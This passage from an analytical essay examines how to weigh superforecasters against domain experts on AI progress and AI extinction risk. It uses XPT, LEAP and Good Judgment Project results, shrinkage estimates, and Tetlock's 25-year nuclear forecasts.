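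The AI 2025 survey also covered FrontierMath. Its respondents, who had sought out an AI forecasting survey, were almost exactly right about the end of 2025. Most LEAP panelists, a more senior group, answered months later and still gave lower figures for a date a year further away. Progress on FrontierMath was therefore possible to foresee. A judge who hears that "experts" underestimated AI should ask which experts, because forecasts vary a great deal with how the forecasters were recruited.

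Todd chose to write about these forecasts because they had been too low. He scored his own forecasts carefully, counting three results within his ranges and two misses, both because he had predicted too little progress. But many of his questions are about the end of 2026, and he published in October. As with the IMO question, a forecast of slow progress can be proved wrong months early, but one of fast progress can't be until the deadline. Todd's forecast of $225 billion in AI revenue at the end of 2026 may prove too high, but nobody could count it as a miss in October. Any tally made before the deadline will therefore contain too many underestimates, although the gaps on FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro are too large for this alone to explain.

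Some forecasts predicted faster progress than has occurred. Todd reports that events have moved 70–90% as quickly as in *AI 2027*, a scenario of unusually rapid progress, although the leading company's revenue was well above the scenario's figure. He and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now.

### One big failure or a faulty method

People who study forecasting disagree about what this record means. In November 2026 Scott Alexander described the dispute on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, after talking to researchers at FRI. Some experts see no special problem, because good forecasters get some questions wrong and the misses between 2022 and 2026 may amount to one big failure, since AI capabilities are correlated. They expect later forecasts to do about as well as forecasts usually do.

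Others think the usual methods work badly on AI. Superforecasters typically start from how often similar things happened in the past, then adjust slightly for the present case. In most fields, this beats reasoning from first principles or from one big idea. AI may be an exception, because one big idea, scaling laws, has worked unusually well there. Scaling laws are the regular relationships between the resources used to train a model and its performance.

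The two views imply different results for forecasts made in 2026. If the usual methods are sound, forecasters who had seen three years of underestimates should have adjusted, so about half of the results should exceed the forecasters' medians and about 80% should fall inside their 80% ranges. If the methods are faulty, most results should again be above the medians, and many should be above the ranges. Forecasters who extend recent trends should also be more accurate than those who start from older history.

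The first view is weak as a prediction unless its defenders say in advance when the big failure ends. If it lasts from 2022 to 2026, they can count another year of underestimates in 2026 as part of the same failure, then extend it again in 2027. The LEAP panelists who forecast LiveCodeBench Pro in late 2025 already knew about the earlier misses, so their error is more than a repetition of the one in 2022, though it isn't wholly separate either. Todd explains that in early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often put his forecasts halfway between the older trend and the newer one. That was reasonable at the time, but those forecasts were too low because the faster trend continued.

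The AI 2025 survey gives mixed evidence on the two views. Its respondents' forecasts were close on most benchmarks, which counts against the idea that no one can forecast AI progress well. But the respondents were much more focused on AI than ordinary superforecasters, and Epoch AI found that some of the worst forecasts on Cybench came from ignoring the existing trend. This mildly supports the second view. The evidence against it is that respondents with short timelines, who presumably believed in the big ideas more strongly, did no better than the rest.

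A few individual forecasts from 2026 already look too low. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reported in March that her 14 January forecasts for METR's software tasks were much too conservative. She had come third in the AI 2025 survey and was by then working at METR, so inexperience and reliance on distant history are poor explanations for her error. She later thought AI had also disproved her prediction that it would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal, but in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) she found that case more ambiguous than she had assumed.

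The successor to the AI 2025 survey will be a better test. Its respondents had to answer by 25 January 2026, before any of these results, and its questions cover benchmarks, revenue and public opinion. We can use it to see whether a similar crowd can repeat the earlier success, but we won't learn much about superforecasters unless enough of them took part to be scored separately.

As his most striking example, Alexander writes that in the summer of 2026 the best human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem that year. These are seven famous mathematical problems, each with a million-dollar prize. In September OpenAI announced a solution to the one about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids. Todd, writing a month later, says that AI seems to have solved the problem but that formal validation could take several years. Until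 the solution is validated, the 5% forecast is only a probable miss. The exact wording of the question also matters, since a correct proof that mathematicians haven't accepted by December might not count as a solution in 2026.

A judge can still use a result like this by averaging over the possible outcomes. Suppose one forecaster had given a 5% chance of a solution and another 20%, and the judge began with equal trust in both. If the proof is right, her trust in the second forecaster should rise to 80%. If it's wrong, it should fall to about 46%. If she is 80% confident in the proof, her trust should be 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 46%, or about 73% (own calculation from assumed forecasts).

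Experts and superforecasters can't be compared this way, because Alexander gives no expert forecast from the same summer. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers who had published at top AI conferences. Their median date for AI solving an open problem of this kind was about 2054, so mainstream AI researchers didn't expect it so soon.

### Spreading questions over different causes

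Choosing questions with different causes will improve future evidence more than asking many questions. By the effective sample size formula, twenty questions whose errors have a correlation of 0.7 count as only 1.4 independent questions. If the twenty are instead divided into four sets of five, with the same correlation within each set and none between sets, each set counts as 5/(1 + 4 × 0.7) ≈ 1.32 questions, and the four together count as about 5.3.

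Unrelated sets of questions are hard to find, at least if they all have to be about AI. If errors in different sets had a correlation of 0.2 instead of 0, the twenty questions would count as 2.9 independent ones (own calculation). That is still twice the number for twenty questions about benchmarks.

The AI 2025 survey suggests which kinds of question depend on different causes. Its median was about right on benchmarks, much too low on revenue and much too high on public concern. A single burst of faster progress can't explain all three results. Open Philanthropy's analysis of an earlier Metaculus tournament found that forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks. A useful set of questions would combine test scores with company revenue, employment, public opinion and recorded accidents or misuse. Questions about accidents and misuse also bear more on the eventual disagreement about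 extinction than another mathematics test would.

The groups also need to disagree. Two groups that both give an event a 40% chance will score the same whatever happens, and LEAP's experts and superforecasters will score nearly the same on METR's time horizon. An organiser could run a short preliminary survey and keep the questions with the widest gaps. This doesn't favour either group, as long as the organiser picks the questions before anyone knows the answers and includes some on which the group that usually expects faster change expects slower change than the other.

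### Asking how the results go together

The XPT's separate forecasts left a wide range of possible likelihood ratios because nobody asked participants how they thought the results were related. For two results, an organiser can find this out by asking for the probability of the first, then the probability of the second if the first happens and if it doesn't. A full joint forecast for five yes-or-no questions requires 31 numbers, which is too many for most people.

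A simpler method is to ask about the common cause first. Each forecaster gives probabilities for slow, medium and fast AI progress, defined by some overall index of capabilities, and then answers every question once for each case. The probability of the full set of results is

P(all results) = sum over cases c of P(c) × P(result 1 given c) × P(result 2 given c) × …

Suppose a forecaster gives fast progress 20%, medium progress 50% and slow progress 30%. She thinks each of two high test scores has an 80% chance under fast progress, a 10% chance under medium progress and no chance under slow progress. Her probability for either score alone is 21%. Multiplying 21% by itself gives 4.4% for both, but her actual joint probability is 0.2 × 0.8² + 0.5 × 0.1² = 13.3%. If both scores occur, treating the forecasts as independent would understate the probability she gave them by a factor of three. (The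 example is an assumption. The formula also requires that nothing else connects the results once the speed of progress is known, so the index has to be a good one.)

Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, also recommend conditional questions, but they want the forecasts to show policymakers how an investment or a treaty would change what happens. That requires a causal estimate, which is much harder to check. Alexander gives the example of a party that wins an election because the economy is already bad, so that a bad economy follows its victory without being caused by it. Scoring forecasters requires only ordinary conditional forecasts, which an organiser can check whenever the condition comes true.

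People may still find such questions difficult. According to Alexander, FRI tested AI forecasting programs about a year earlier and found that they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. FRI is preparing a better measurement. An organiser should therefore include some practice questions and check that each person's answers add up.

### Fixing the scoring in advance

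Before the first forecast, organisers should publish the scoring rules, including how they will turn percentiles into a probability for the result, how they will combine individual forecasts into a group forecast, and which simple methods, such as extending the trend, the groups have to beat. Leaving any of these choices until later lets somebody pick the version that favours one side, perhaps without noticing.

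Defining what counts as a result needs as much attention as the mathematics. Soon after Steinhardt's second-year results, a reader pointed out that GPT-4 had scored 84.3% on MATH when it could run computer code, compared with the official record of 69.6%. Another replied that the original rules banned such tools, but a third could not find that ban in the text of the Metaculus question. The result therefore differed by almost 15 points depending on a rule that forecasters might never have read.

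Other benchmarks change while people are forecasting them. The maintainers of OSWorld altered most of its tasks in July 2025, and a tenth of them use live data from the web. The survey's RE-Bench result came from only five of the benchmark's seven tasks. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its risk ratings in April 2025, so the question about that rating was never resolved. A good rule would specify a fixed version of each test, who decides disputed cases, and what happens if the source disappears.

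How reliable forecasters look can also depend on the deadline. The result that made the first-year MATH forecasts look too pessimistic appeared one day before the contest's cut-off. If it had come two days later, the same forecasts would have looked too optimistic. Asking about several dates reduces this dependence, as long as organisers don't count the overlapping results as separate successes or failures.

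Finally, the person who resolves the questions should not compete. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project chose the scoring method for the AI 2025 survey and resolved its questions, but he also entered it, keeping his entry anonymous on the leaderboard. Independent resolution would be better, because a competitor's judgement on a close case can be biased even if nobody knows his score.

### An XPT question due by 2030

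More of the XPT's own questions will resolve in 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, they include the date of the first publicly known advanced AI, spending on computer research in the United States and the share of people in rich countries who are working or looking for work. Others cover global temperature, renewable energy, nuclear weapons and health emergencies. These outcomes have a good variety of causes, but everyone made the forecasts in 2022, so the results will show how the groups' original views fared over a longer time but not whether anyone learned from the first surprises.

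One question asks whether Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%. If he does, the likelihood ratio is 9/1 = 9 in the domain experts' favour. If he doesn't, it is 99/91 = 1.09 in the superforecasters' favour. A judge who trusted the groups equally would raise the domain experts' share of that trust from 50% to 90% after a yes, or lower it to about 48% after a no.

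Both groups thought a no was much more likely than a yes, so we would learn almost nothing from a no. It would take about 26 independent questions like this, all resolving no, to offset the evidence from a single yes (own calculation). Survival until 2100 would be similarly weak evidence for judging the extinction forecasts.

A yes would also have a likelihood ratio below 9 for anyone who had already counted the four benchmark results, because the same fast progress would be partly responsible for all five. At an error correlation of 0.7, adding the yes to those four results raises the scaled likelihood ratio from 3.8 to 5.3, a factor of only 1.4 (own calculation). A better AI test than the four benchmarks would have reduced this overlap.

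Besides having only five answers from domain experts, the XPT question depends on Bostrom's opinion and choice of words, and he might use a stricter or looser definition of AGI than the forecasters had in mind. LEAP's version specifies what an AI system must be able to do and at what cost, and asks when more than half of the panel will agree that such a system exists. FRI could improve the XPT question by asking both groups for a new forecast now, under a fixed definition. The result in 2030 would then test what each group believes after seeing several years of unexpectedly fast progress.

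## Combining the new evidence with the earlier track record

How much a judge should trust each group after the four AI results also depends on her prior, which should reflect the evidence available in mid-2022, before any of those questions had resolved. The prior consists of the lead she would have expected one group to have on AI questions and the margin of error on that estimate. Superforecasters' record on world politics and a few earlier comparisons between skilled forecasters and professionals help her estimate the lead. The margin of error depends on how well forecasting skill carries over from one subject to another.

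### The Good Judgment Project's record

In 2011 IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services, started a forecasting tournament between five university-based groups. The Good Judgment Project beat the others two years in a row. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) analysed those two years, which covered 199 questions. IARPA chose the questions, such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear device by a certain date or whether Moody's would downgrade Greek debt. The questions stayed open for an average of 109 days, and none lasted longer than 14 months.

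The analysis covers 743 volunteers who took part in both years. They averaged 0.30 on a version of the Brier score that runs from 0 to 2, while spreading probability evenly over the possible answers would have scored 0.53. Differences in skill lasted. After the first 25 questions closed, when participants had attempted an average of 15, the researchers picked out the 100 best and the 100 worst forecasters. The two groups stayed about half a standard deviation apart for the rest of the tournament.

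Superforecasters were a much smaller group. *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023) reports that the project ranked forecasters at the end of each season, which lasted about nine months and had more than 100 questions, and that the top 2% became superforecasters. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, the best superforecaster in the second year, Doug Lorch, scored 0.14, more than 60% better than the control group.

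If luck had put these people at the top, most of them should have fallen back the next year. AI Impacts reports that roughly 70% kept their status from one year to the next. As a group, they stayed highly accurate over hundreds of questions, according to *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions*. But the project also put them in elite teams, and Mellers and colleagues found that people in teams forecast better than people working alone, so some of the lasting advantage may come from the teams.

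Good Judgment's *Superforecasters: A Decade of Stochastic Dominance* (2021) compares superforecasters with users of the company's public forecasting site. The public users' average error a month before a question resolved was larger than the superforecasters' at any point in the last 300 days before resolution. The company is reporting on its own product, but the gap is large and agrees with the academic results. However, the comparison doesn't cover forecasts made more than 300 days ahead, and it compares superforecasters only with members of the public who signed up to a website.

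### Superforecasters against experts

To set a prior for the XPT, we need to know how superforecasters compare with experts on the subject. Three months before the tournament began, the forum users technicalities and Misha_Yagudin and the research consultancy Arb (2022) reviewed all the studies they could find on this in *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*. They were almost certain that top forecasters beat the public and simple statistical models. They found surprisingly few comparisons with experts, and most of those were poor, because the experts had goals besides accuracy or were too few to produce a good group forecast.

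In the best study the reviewers found, forecasters and health professionals performed about equally well. In an unpublished study, the only one to compare a crowd of forecasters with a crowd of experts, the forecasters had an advantage of about 3%. The reviewers also went back to Philip Tetlock's 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment* and found that its main experiment compared experts forecasting in their own area with equally qualified experts from outside it. They and others had remembered the book as showing that top generalists match experts.

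The best-known claim in this field is that superforecasters did 30% better than intelligence analysts with access to secret information. The journalist David Ignatius reported something close to this in the *Washington Post* in November 2013. People usually support the claim with a later study by Seth Goldstein, the IARPA official who managed the tournament. Goldstein found that on 139 questions in 2013 and 2014, the Good Judgment Project's best method was 34.7% more accurate than the Intelligence Community Prediction Market, an internal market where analysts bet on events.

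Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, both on Good Judgment's own staff, have since explained the limits of that result in *Comparing superforecasting and the intelligence community*. The winning forecasts came from ordinary forecasters as well as superforecasters, and the company has no data on whether any individual superforecaster beat any individual analyst. Fewer than a fifth of the 139 questions had closed when Ignatius published his article, so his 30% must have come at least partly from somewhere else.

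The two sides also combined their forecasts differently. The Good Judgment Project used an algorithm that gave more weight to people with good records and then pushed the result towards 0 or 1. The analysts had only market prices. When the project's volunteers used a prediction market too, they did about as well as the analysts, and technicalities and colleagues conclude that the algorithm probably accounts for part of the 34.7%. Goldstein's team picked this algorithm after seeing how several had performed, though the team replied that other methods came within 2% of it.

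Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler offer an indirect comparison. The following year, superforecasters had their own market, and its accuracy did not differ significantly from the algorithm's. If the two were equally accurate, a superforecaster market the year before would have beaten the analysts' market by about as much as the algorithm did. But this comparison combines results from two different years, and the lack of a significant difference doesn't prove the two were equally accurate.

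It is also unclear how well the analysts' market represented expert opinion. Its participants were a small, self-selected part of the intelligence community, and *Too soon to tell* (2019) suggests that people who like making numerical forecasts may also be better at them. If so, the market would be harder to beat than the typical analyst. But a commenter on the 2022 review noted that analysts are specialists, and nobody outside knows how often they bet on subjects where they are amateurs, as an expert on the Horn of Africa would be when forecasting the price of the rouble.

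Analysts usually produce written reports, which rarely contain probabilities. *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports* had readers translate the wording of 41 reports into probabilities so that the reports could be compared with the market. The readers' average Brier scores ranged from 0.145 to 0.362, so the reports' apparent accuracy depended heavily on the reader.

These comparisons justify expecting superforecasters to be about as good as experts, or somewhat better. The two scores behind the 34.7% were 0.23 for the analysts' market and 0.15 for the algorithm. If every forecast had been equally far from the truth, the analysts would have given the actual outcome a probability of 66% and the algorithm 73%, which would put the algorithm ahead by 0.09 in log score per question (own calculation). The real lead could have been larger, because the log score penalises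 confident mistakes heavily. Even so, a judge who expected superforecasters to lead AI specialists by 0.3 per question held a strong opinion.

Some evidence from before the tournament pointed the other way. In March 2022, technicalities and colleagues estimated a 40% chance that expertise could bring significant advantages in more complex fields such as machine learning. They argued that people need some understanding of the technology to predict how it will scale and what new abilities will appear.

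### General skill and skill on AI

A simple model separates general forecasting skill from skill on one subject. Take the domain experts' lead in log score per question, with negative values meaning that superforecasters are ahead. The lead on question i in subject s is

lead(i) = G + D(s) + noise(i).

G is the part of the lead that comes from general forecasting skill and applies to every subject. D(s) is the deviation from G for subject s, which would be positive for AI if knowing the field helps more there than usual. The noise is whatever else affects a single question. A judge choosing whom to trust on AI needs to know G + D(AI). For simplicity, we treat world politics as the standard case, with a deviation of 0.

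Suppose the two groups had answered 200 independent questions on world politics, superforecasters had led by an average of 0.3, and the noise had a standard deviation of 1 per question. (Nobody has run this comparison, so these are assumptions.) The standard error of the average is 1/√200 = 0.07, so the judge knows G quite precisely. But none of the 200 questions involved D(AI), and she knows no more about it than before. If she thinks it is probably within about half a log unit of zero, with a standard deviation of 0.495, her uncertainty about the lead on AI is

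√(0.07² + 0.495²) ≈ 0.50.

With 2,000 questions on world politics, the standard error of G would fall to 0.02, but her uncertainty about AI would still be 0.50.

AI results measure only the sum of G and D(AI), plus noise, so the judge should divide the resulting change in her estimate between the two in proportion to her prior variance for each. Here G gets 2% of the change and D(AI) gets 98%. If four independent AI results give the experts an average lead of 1.04, as the XPT's four did, her estimate moves from −0.3 to about 0.37 for AI and from −0.30 to −0.29 for elections (own calculations). She now expects the AI specialists to do better on AI but still expects superforecasters to do better on elections.

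This depends on how much a forecaster's skill varies between subjects. Mellers and colleagues sorted their questions by region, by format and by how long they stayed open, and found each time that a single skill accounted for much of the variation in people's accuracy. That suggests a forecaster's skill varies little within world politics, but none of their questions tested whether it carries over to machine learning. If a judge believed it carried over almost perfectly, with a standard deviation of only 0.1 for D(AI), even four independent AI results would move her estimate only from −0.3 to about −0.22 (own calculation).

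### Working the shrinkage

The estimate for AI lies between the prior and the observed average because a few noisy results shouldn't count in full. Statisticians call this shrinkage. If the prior has mean m and standard deviation τ, and n independent questions with noise σ give an average lead of x, the new estimate is

(m/τ² + n·x/σ²) / (1/τ² + n/σ²).

Each piece of information gets a weight equal to one divided by its variance. If we assume τ = 0.5 and σ = 1, the prior has a weight of 1/τ² = 4 and each independent question has a weight of 1/σ² = 1, so the prior counts as much as four independent questions.

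If the XPT's four questions were independent, a judge with no prior preference would estimate the experts' advantage at (0 + 4 × 1.04)/8 = 0.52. At an error correlation of 0.7, the four questions provide only as much information as 1.3 independent ones, and the estimate falls to 1.3 × 1.04/5.3 ≈ 0.25. The table also includes a judge whose prior favours superforecasters by 0.3, and shows the probability each judge should assign to the experts being really better on AI questions (own calculations).

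| Independent questions | Prior mean | New estimate of the experts' lead | Chance the experts are better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 0.52 | 93% |
| 4 | −0.3 | 0.37 | 85% |
| 1.3 | 0 | 0.25 | 72% |
| 1.3 | −0.3 | 0.03 | 53% |

With a lead of 0.25, the experts would give the actual outcome of a typical new AI question about 1.3 times the probability superforecasters give it, compared with 2.8 times on the four resolved questions. The last judge in the table ends almost undecided, much like the judge who started at odds of 4:1 for superforecasters and applied the likelihood ratio of 3.7.

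So two people can agree on the results, the method and the correlation, and one can reasonably prefer the experts while the other sees no difference. They started 0.3 apart and are still 0.23 apart after 1.3 effective questions. They would need 36 independent questions to narrow the gap to 0.03. More benchmark results from the same period would hardly help, because at a correlation of 0.7 any number of them counts as at most 1.43 independent questions, which leaves a gap of 0.22 (own calculations).

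People can also agree on the prior's mean but disagree about its standard deviation. Suppose two judges both start at −0.3 and count the evidence as 1.3 questions. One thinks skill varies little between subjects and uses a standard deviation of 0.25. She ends at −0.20, still favouring superforecasters. The other thinks subject knowledge can matter a lot, uses a standard deviation of 1, and ends at 0.46 in favour of the experts (own calculations). They disagree about whether being good at forecasting elections makes someone good at forecasting AI, and arguing about the MATH results would not settle that.

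### How many questions it takes to measure skill

Several research groups have built statistical models of forecasting skill. Most use item response theory, which psychologists developed for educational tests. Unlike a plain average, which treats every question alike, an item response model estimates each person's skill together with the properties of each question, including how hard it is and how well it separates good forecasters from bad ones. Merkle, Steyvers and colleagues, in *Item Response Models of Probability Judgments*, applied such a model to a geopolitical forecasting tournament. People in the tournament chose which questions to answer, so without an adjustment for difficulty they could look skilled by choosing easy ones.

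*An IRT forecasting model* (Bo, Budescu and colleagues, 2017) tested a version of this approach, based on item response theory (IRT), on the Good Judgment Project's data. The model's estimates from the first three years predicted forecasters' Brier scores in the fourth year better than the forecasters' earlier average scores did. The choice of model can also change conclusions. The project had found that teams and training improved forecasting ability, but *Rethinking the Role of Teams and Training in Geopolitical Forecasting*, a reanalysis using IRT, interpreted the results differently.

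A second IARPA tournament, in 2018 and 2019, suggests roughly how many questions such a model needs. Researchers from SAGE, one of the competing groups, estimated each person's skill from the questions that had resolved so far, then tried to predict their accuracy on later ones. After as few as 20 questions, past performance predicted later accuracy better than intelligence tests and other background information did. In the first season, however, the number of forecasts a person had made was a better predictor than their estimated skill until about 40 questions had resolved. After 80 questions, the full model explained 57% of the lasting differences in accuracy between people. In the second season, it explained 35% after 80 questions and 53% after 200.

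We can make a similar estimate from the Good Judgment Project's first two years. Mellers and colleagues report an internal consistency of 0.88 for people's scores, where 0 would mean the differences between people were all luck and 1 would mean they were all skill. Luck and skill contribute equally to the differences after about 16 questions if that figure applies to the 121 questions the average participant attempted, or after about 27 if it applies to all 199. With four questions, skill would account for only 13–20% of the differences (own calculations).

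The shrinkage example above gives new evidence much more weight, reaching equal weight after four questions. Replacing four with 16 or 27 would cut the estimate for a judge with no preference from 0.25 to between 0.05 and 0.08. But the figures of 16 and 27 describe individual volunteers, while the XPT compares the combined forecasts of two groups that openly disagreed about AI, so the noise could be smaller and the real difference larger. If we treat the four AI results as yes-or-no events that each had an even chance, the noise is about 0.6 per question instead of 1, and the estimate rises to 0.49 (own calculations). I think the assumed values are reasonable, but nobody has measured them for groups like these.

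### Ways the calculation goes wrong

The easiest mistake is to choose the prior after seeing the result. With 1.3 effective questions, a prior mean of −0.34 eliminates the experts' lead, while a prior mean of +0.32 produces a lead of 0.5 (own calculations). Both priors sound moderate, so someone who wants a particular conclusion could sincerely defend whichever one supports it. The best protection is to use opinions published before the results, such as the 40% from March 2022. Where there are none, a judge should show the result for several priors and let readers pick the one they would have held.

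A judge can also double count evidence through her prior. Suppose she has already used the four benchmark results to reach an estimate of 0.25 and now treats that as her prior. If she applies the same results again, her estimate rises to 0.41 without any new evidence (own calculation). This is easy to do by accident, because few people remember exactly what changed their minds.

The XPT's overall result can cause the same problem in a less obvious way. The near-tie over all 38 resolved questions already includes the experts' lead on the four AI questions, so it isn't a good reason for a prior of zero. A prior based on the other 34 should lean slightly towards superforecasters. That prior would still use results that nobody had in 2022, which is legitimate as long as the judge leaves out anything driven by the same burst of AI progress.

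Finally, an analyst may report one value of the error correlation as if someone had measured it, though nobody has. For the judge whose prior was −0.3, the experts lead by 0.08 at a correlation of 0.5, but superforecasters lead by 0.01 at a correlation of 0.9. For the judge with no preference, the experts lead by 0.30 and 0.22 at the same two values (own calculations). The first judge's preferred group therefore depends on the assumed correlation, while the second judge should favour the experts at any plausible value.

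## Carrying the judgement over to catastrophe questions decades away

The results so far help a judge decide whom to trust on AI questions that resolve within about three years. She also has to decide how much of that trust to extend to the 0.38% and 3% estimates for 2100.

The most obvious difference is the horizon. In October 2022 the participants were forecasting about two years ahead for MATH and 78 years ahead for extinction. Over the longer period, governments, companies and technologies that don't yet exist will affect the outcome. Extinction is also a much rarer event. Models were certain to get some score on MATH, but no technology has ever wiped out humanity, so forecasters have no past frequency to start from.

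Forecasters also get no feedback on extinction. Superforecasters developed their skill on questions that closed within months, which let them notice their errors and adjust. Old long-range forecasts on other subjects are a poor substitute for that feedback because many are too vague to score, as Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* describes. The subject is also different, since benchmark results contain little information about whether a very capable AI would kill nearly everyone.

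### The transfer fraction

The judge can allow for these differences by weakening the evidence before using it. If the short-range questions give a likelihood ratio of R in one group's favour, the judge uses R^k for the long-range question, where k, the transfer fraction, ranges from 0 to 1. Success at forecasting AI benchmarks counts fully as evidence about extinction forecasts at k = 1 and not at all at k = 0. The table applies this to the corrected ratio of 3.7 in the domain experts' favour (own calculations).

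| Transfer fraction k | Likelihood ratio for the extinction question |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 1.1 |
| 0.25 | 1.4 |
| 0.5 | 1.9 |
| 0.75 | 2.7 |
| 1 | 3.7 |

Because ln(R^k) = k × ln R, k is a share of the evidence in log units. Taking a share of the ratio itself would treat the two groups unequally. Moving the experts' ratio of 3.7 halfway to 1 leaves them ahead by a factor of 2.35. If the superforecasters had been ahead by a factor of 3.7 instead, the ratio in the experts' favour would have been 0.27. Moving that halfway to 1 gives 0.64, which leaves the superforecasters ahead by a factor of only 1.6. Raising the ratio to the power k = 0.5 leaves the leading group ahead by a factor of 1.9 in both cases.

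Under the shrinkage model from the previous section, k is roughly the correlation between the experts' lead on short-range AI questions and their lead on catastrophe questions. Suppose the judge is equally uncertain about the two leads and thinks they have a correlation of c. If she then raises her estimate of the short-range lead by some amount, she should raise her estimate of the catastrophe lead by c times that amount.

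To measure that correlation, researchers would need many forecasters with scores on both kinds of question, but nobody has a score on extinction, so the value of k is an assumption. A judge may find it easier to choose k in steps, one for each of the four differences above. If she thinks 70% of the evidence still applies after each step, k is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 0.24, so moderate doubts about each difference produce a large discount.

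### Accuracy and beliefs about risk

The XPT might seem to show that k is close to zero. The Forecasting Research Institute found no significant correlation between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of long-run risk, and the correlation was near zero for every risk it checked.

But these correlations are about what accurate people believe, and k is about whether accurate people stay accurate at long range. Suppose the right probability of extinction is 3%. The ten best short-range forecasters all answer 3%. Of the ten worst, five answer 0.3% and five answer 30%. Short-range accuracy then predicts long-range accuracy perfectly. But the average answer on a logarithmic scale is 3% among both the best and the worst, so the correlation between accuracy and beliefs is zero. (The numbers are invented.)

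A strong correlation wouldn't be conclusive either. If the most accurate participants had all given low estimates, they might have been right, or they might have been friends with the same blind spot. We could only find out whether their estimates were right from the long-range outcomes.

Noise in the accuracy scores also pushes any correlation towards zero. If luck accounts for part of the differences in people's scores, then

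observed correlation = true correlation × √(share of the differences due to skill).

It takes about 100 different questions to separate consistently accurate forecasters from lucky ones, according to Telling the Future's *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, whose author took part in the Good Judgment Project. Only 38 XPT questions had resolved, and most participants had answered only some of them. Among participants who answered ten, skill would account for 27–38% of the differences in accuracy, based on the previous section's figures, where skill and luck contribute equally after 16 to 27 questions. A true correlation of 0.2 would then show up as only 0.10 to 0.12. With 169 participants, a correlation has to reach about 0.15 to be statistically significant (own calculations), so FRI could easily have missed a modest relationship.

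FRI's accuracy scores also cover all 38 questions, not just the AI ones that favoured the domain experts. So the near-zero correlations don't cancel the likelihood ratio of 3.7, but they suggest that good forecasters in general don't tend to give either higher or lower estimates of these risks.

The questions that resolve in 2030 should provide more direct evidence. FRI plans to use them to check whether people who were accurate over two or three years were also accurate over five to eight. That would partly test whether accuracy carries over to longer horizons, but not whether it carries over to rarer events or different subjects.

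### Forecasts scored after 25 years

Researchers need old forecasts that are precise enough to score to find out how well skill lasts over decades. *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) used forecasts from 1988 and 1997 that came from the project behind Tetlock's book *Expert Political Judgment*.

In 1988, 13 people gave the probability that each of about 20 countries or groups would openly become a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997, 34 people answered similar questions and also forecast changes to national borders, including secessions. Tetlock and colleagues counted as specialists those who said the topic was an important part of their professional work. The 1988 group included 4 proliferation specialists, and the 1997 group included 11, along with 9 border specialists. The others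 were well-educated generalists who, unlike the Good Judgment Project's later superforecasters, had not been selected for forecasting skill.

The table gives the average Brier scores, where lower is better.

| Horizon | Nuclear proliferation: specialists | Nuclear proliferation: others | Borders: specialists | Borders: others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 10 years | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
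| 25 years | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The specialists beat the generalists on nuclear proliferation at every horizon. Over 25 years, they gave an average probability of 72% to cases where a country became a nuclear power and 9% to cases where it didn't, so they weren't simply predicting proliferation everywhere. The generalists gave 52% and 13%. On borders, knowledge of the subject made no difference at any horizon, and error grew 2.5 times as fast per year as on proliferation.

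Tetlock and colleagues suggest that this is because proliferation depends partly on well-understood engineering, while there are fewer lasting principles for predicting when a state will break up. It is hard to tell which topic AI extinction resembles more. Hardware costs follow fairly regular trends, but governments' reactions to a dangerous AI look more like border politics.

The proliferation results seem to support a high k when only the horizon changes. In log score, the specialists' lead was 36% of the generalists' average penalty at 5 years, 39% at 10 years and 35% at 25 years (own calculation from rounded scores), so it hardly shrank in relative terms. However, the three horizons overlap. Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, so anyone who gave that a high probability in 1997 gained on the 5-year, 10-year and 25-year questions at once. Good forecasts for a few countries could therefore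 make the lead appear to last 25 years.

Only India, Pakistan and North Korea changed their status during the period. The researchers acknowledge other weaknesses, including a scale that forced participants to choose between 0% and 10% for unlikely events. Participants chose 0% in 65% of all their answers, and they spent only about an hour on the entire proliferation list.

These questions were also much easier than questions about extinction. The researchers chose slow-moving subjects where change was uncommon but not extremely rare. Among the countries on their list, the observed rate of becoming a nuclear power over 25 years was 12%, and 23% of the border questions ended in a change.

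The 1997 group also forecast something closer to a global catastrophe, the use of a nuclear weapon in combat. These were the average answers.

| Nuclear weapon used within | Proliferation specialists | Others |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 5% | 13% |
| 25 years | 11% | 18% |
| 50 years | 29% | 30% |
| 100 years | 40% | 42% |

The specialists have scored better so far because they gave such use a lower probability and it has not happened. But we can learn almost nothing from their record about the chance of nuclear war by 2047 or 2097, because the two groups' forecasts for those dates are nearly identical. In the XPT, by contrast, the groups' forecasts for 2100 still differ by a factor of almost eight, so the choice of k affects the answer.

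The distant nuclear forecasts depended heavily on people's general outlook. Those who considered nuclear deterrence fragile gave much higher probabilities of war within a century, with a correlation of 0.77. A single event could also have reversed the ranking. The specialists' actual average lead in log score corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 1.1 per question. Had a nuclear war broken out between 1997 and 2007, they would have trailed by a factor of about 1.8 per question (own calculations from the published scores).

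### How much of the 0.38% depends on the speed of AI

A judge can also look at how an extinction estimate fits together. If AI can cause extinction only once it is very advanced, then

chance of extinction by 2100 = chance of advanced AI by 2100 × chance of extinction if advanced AI arrives.

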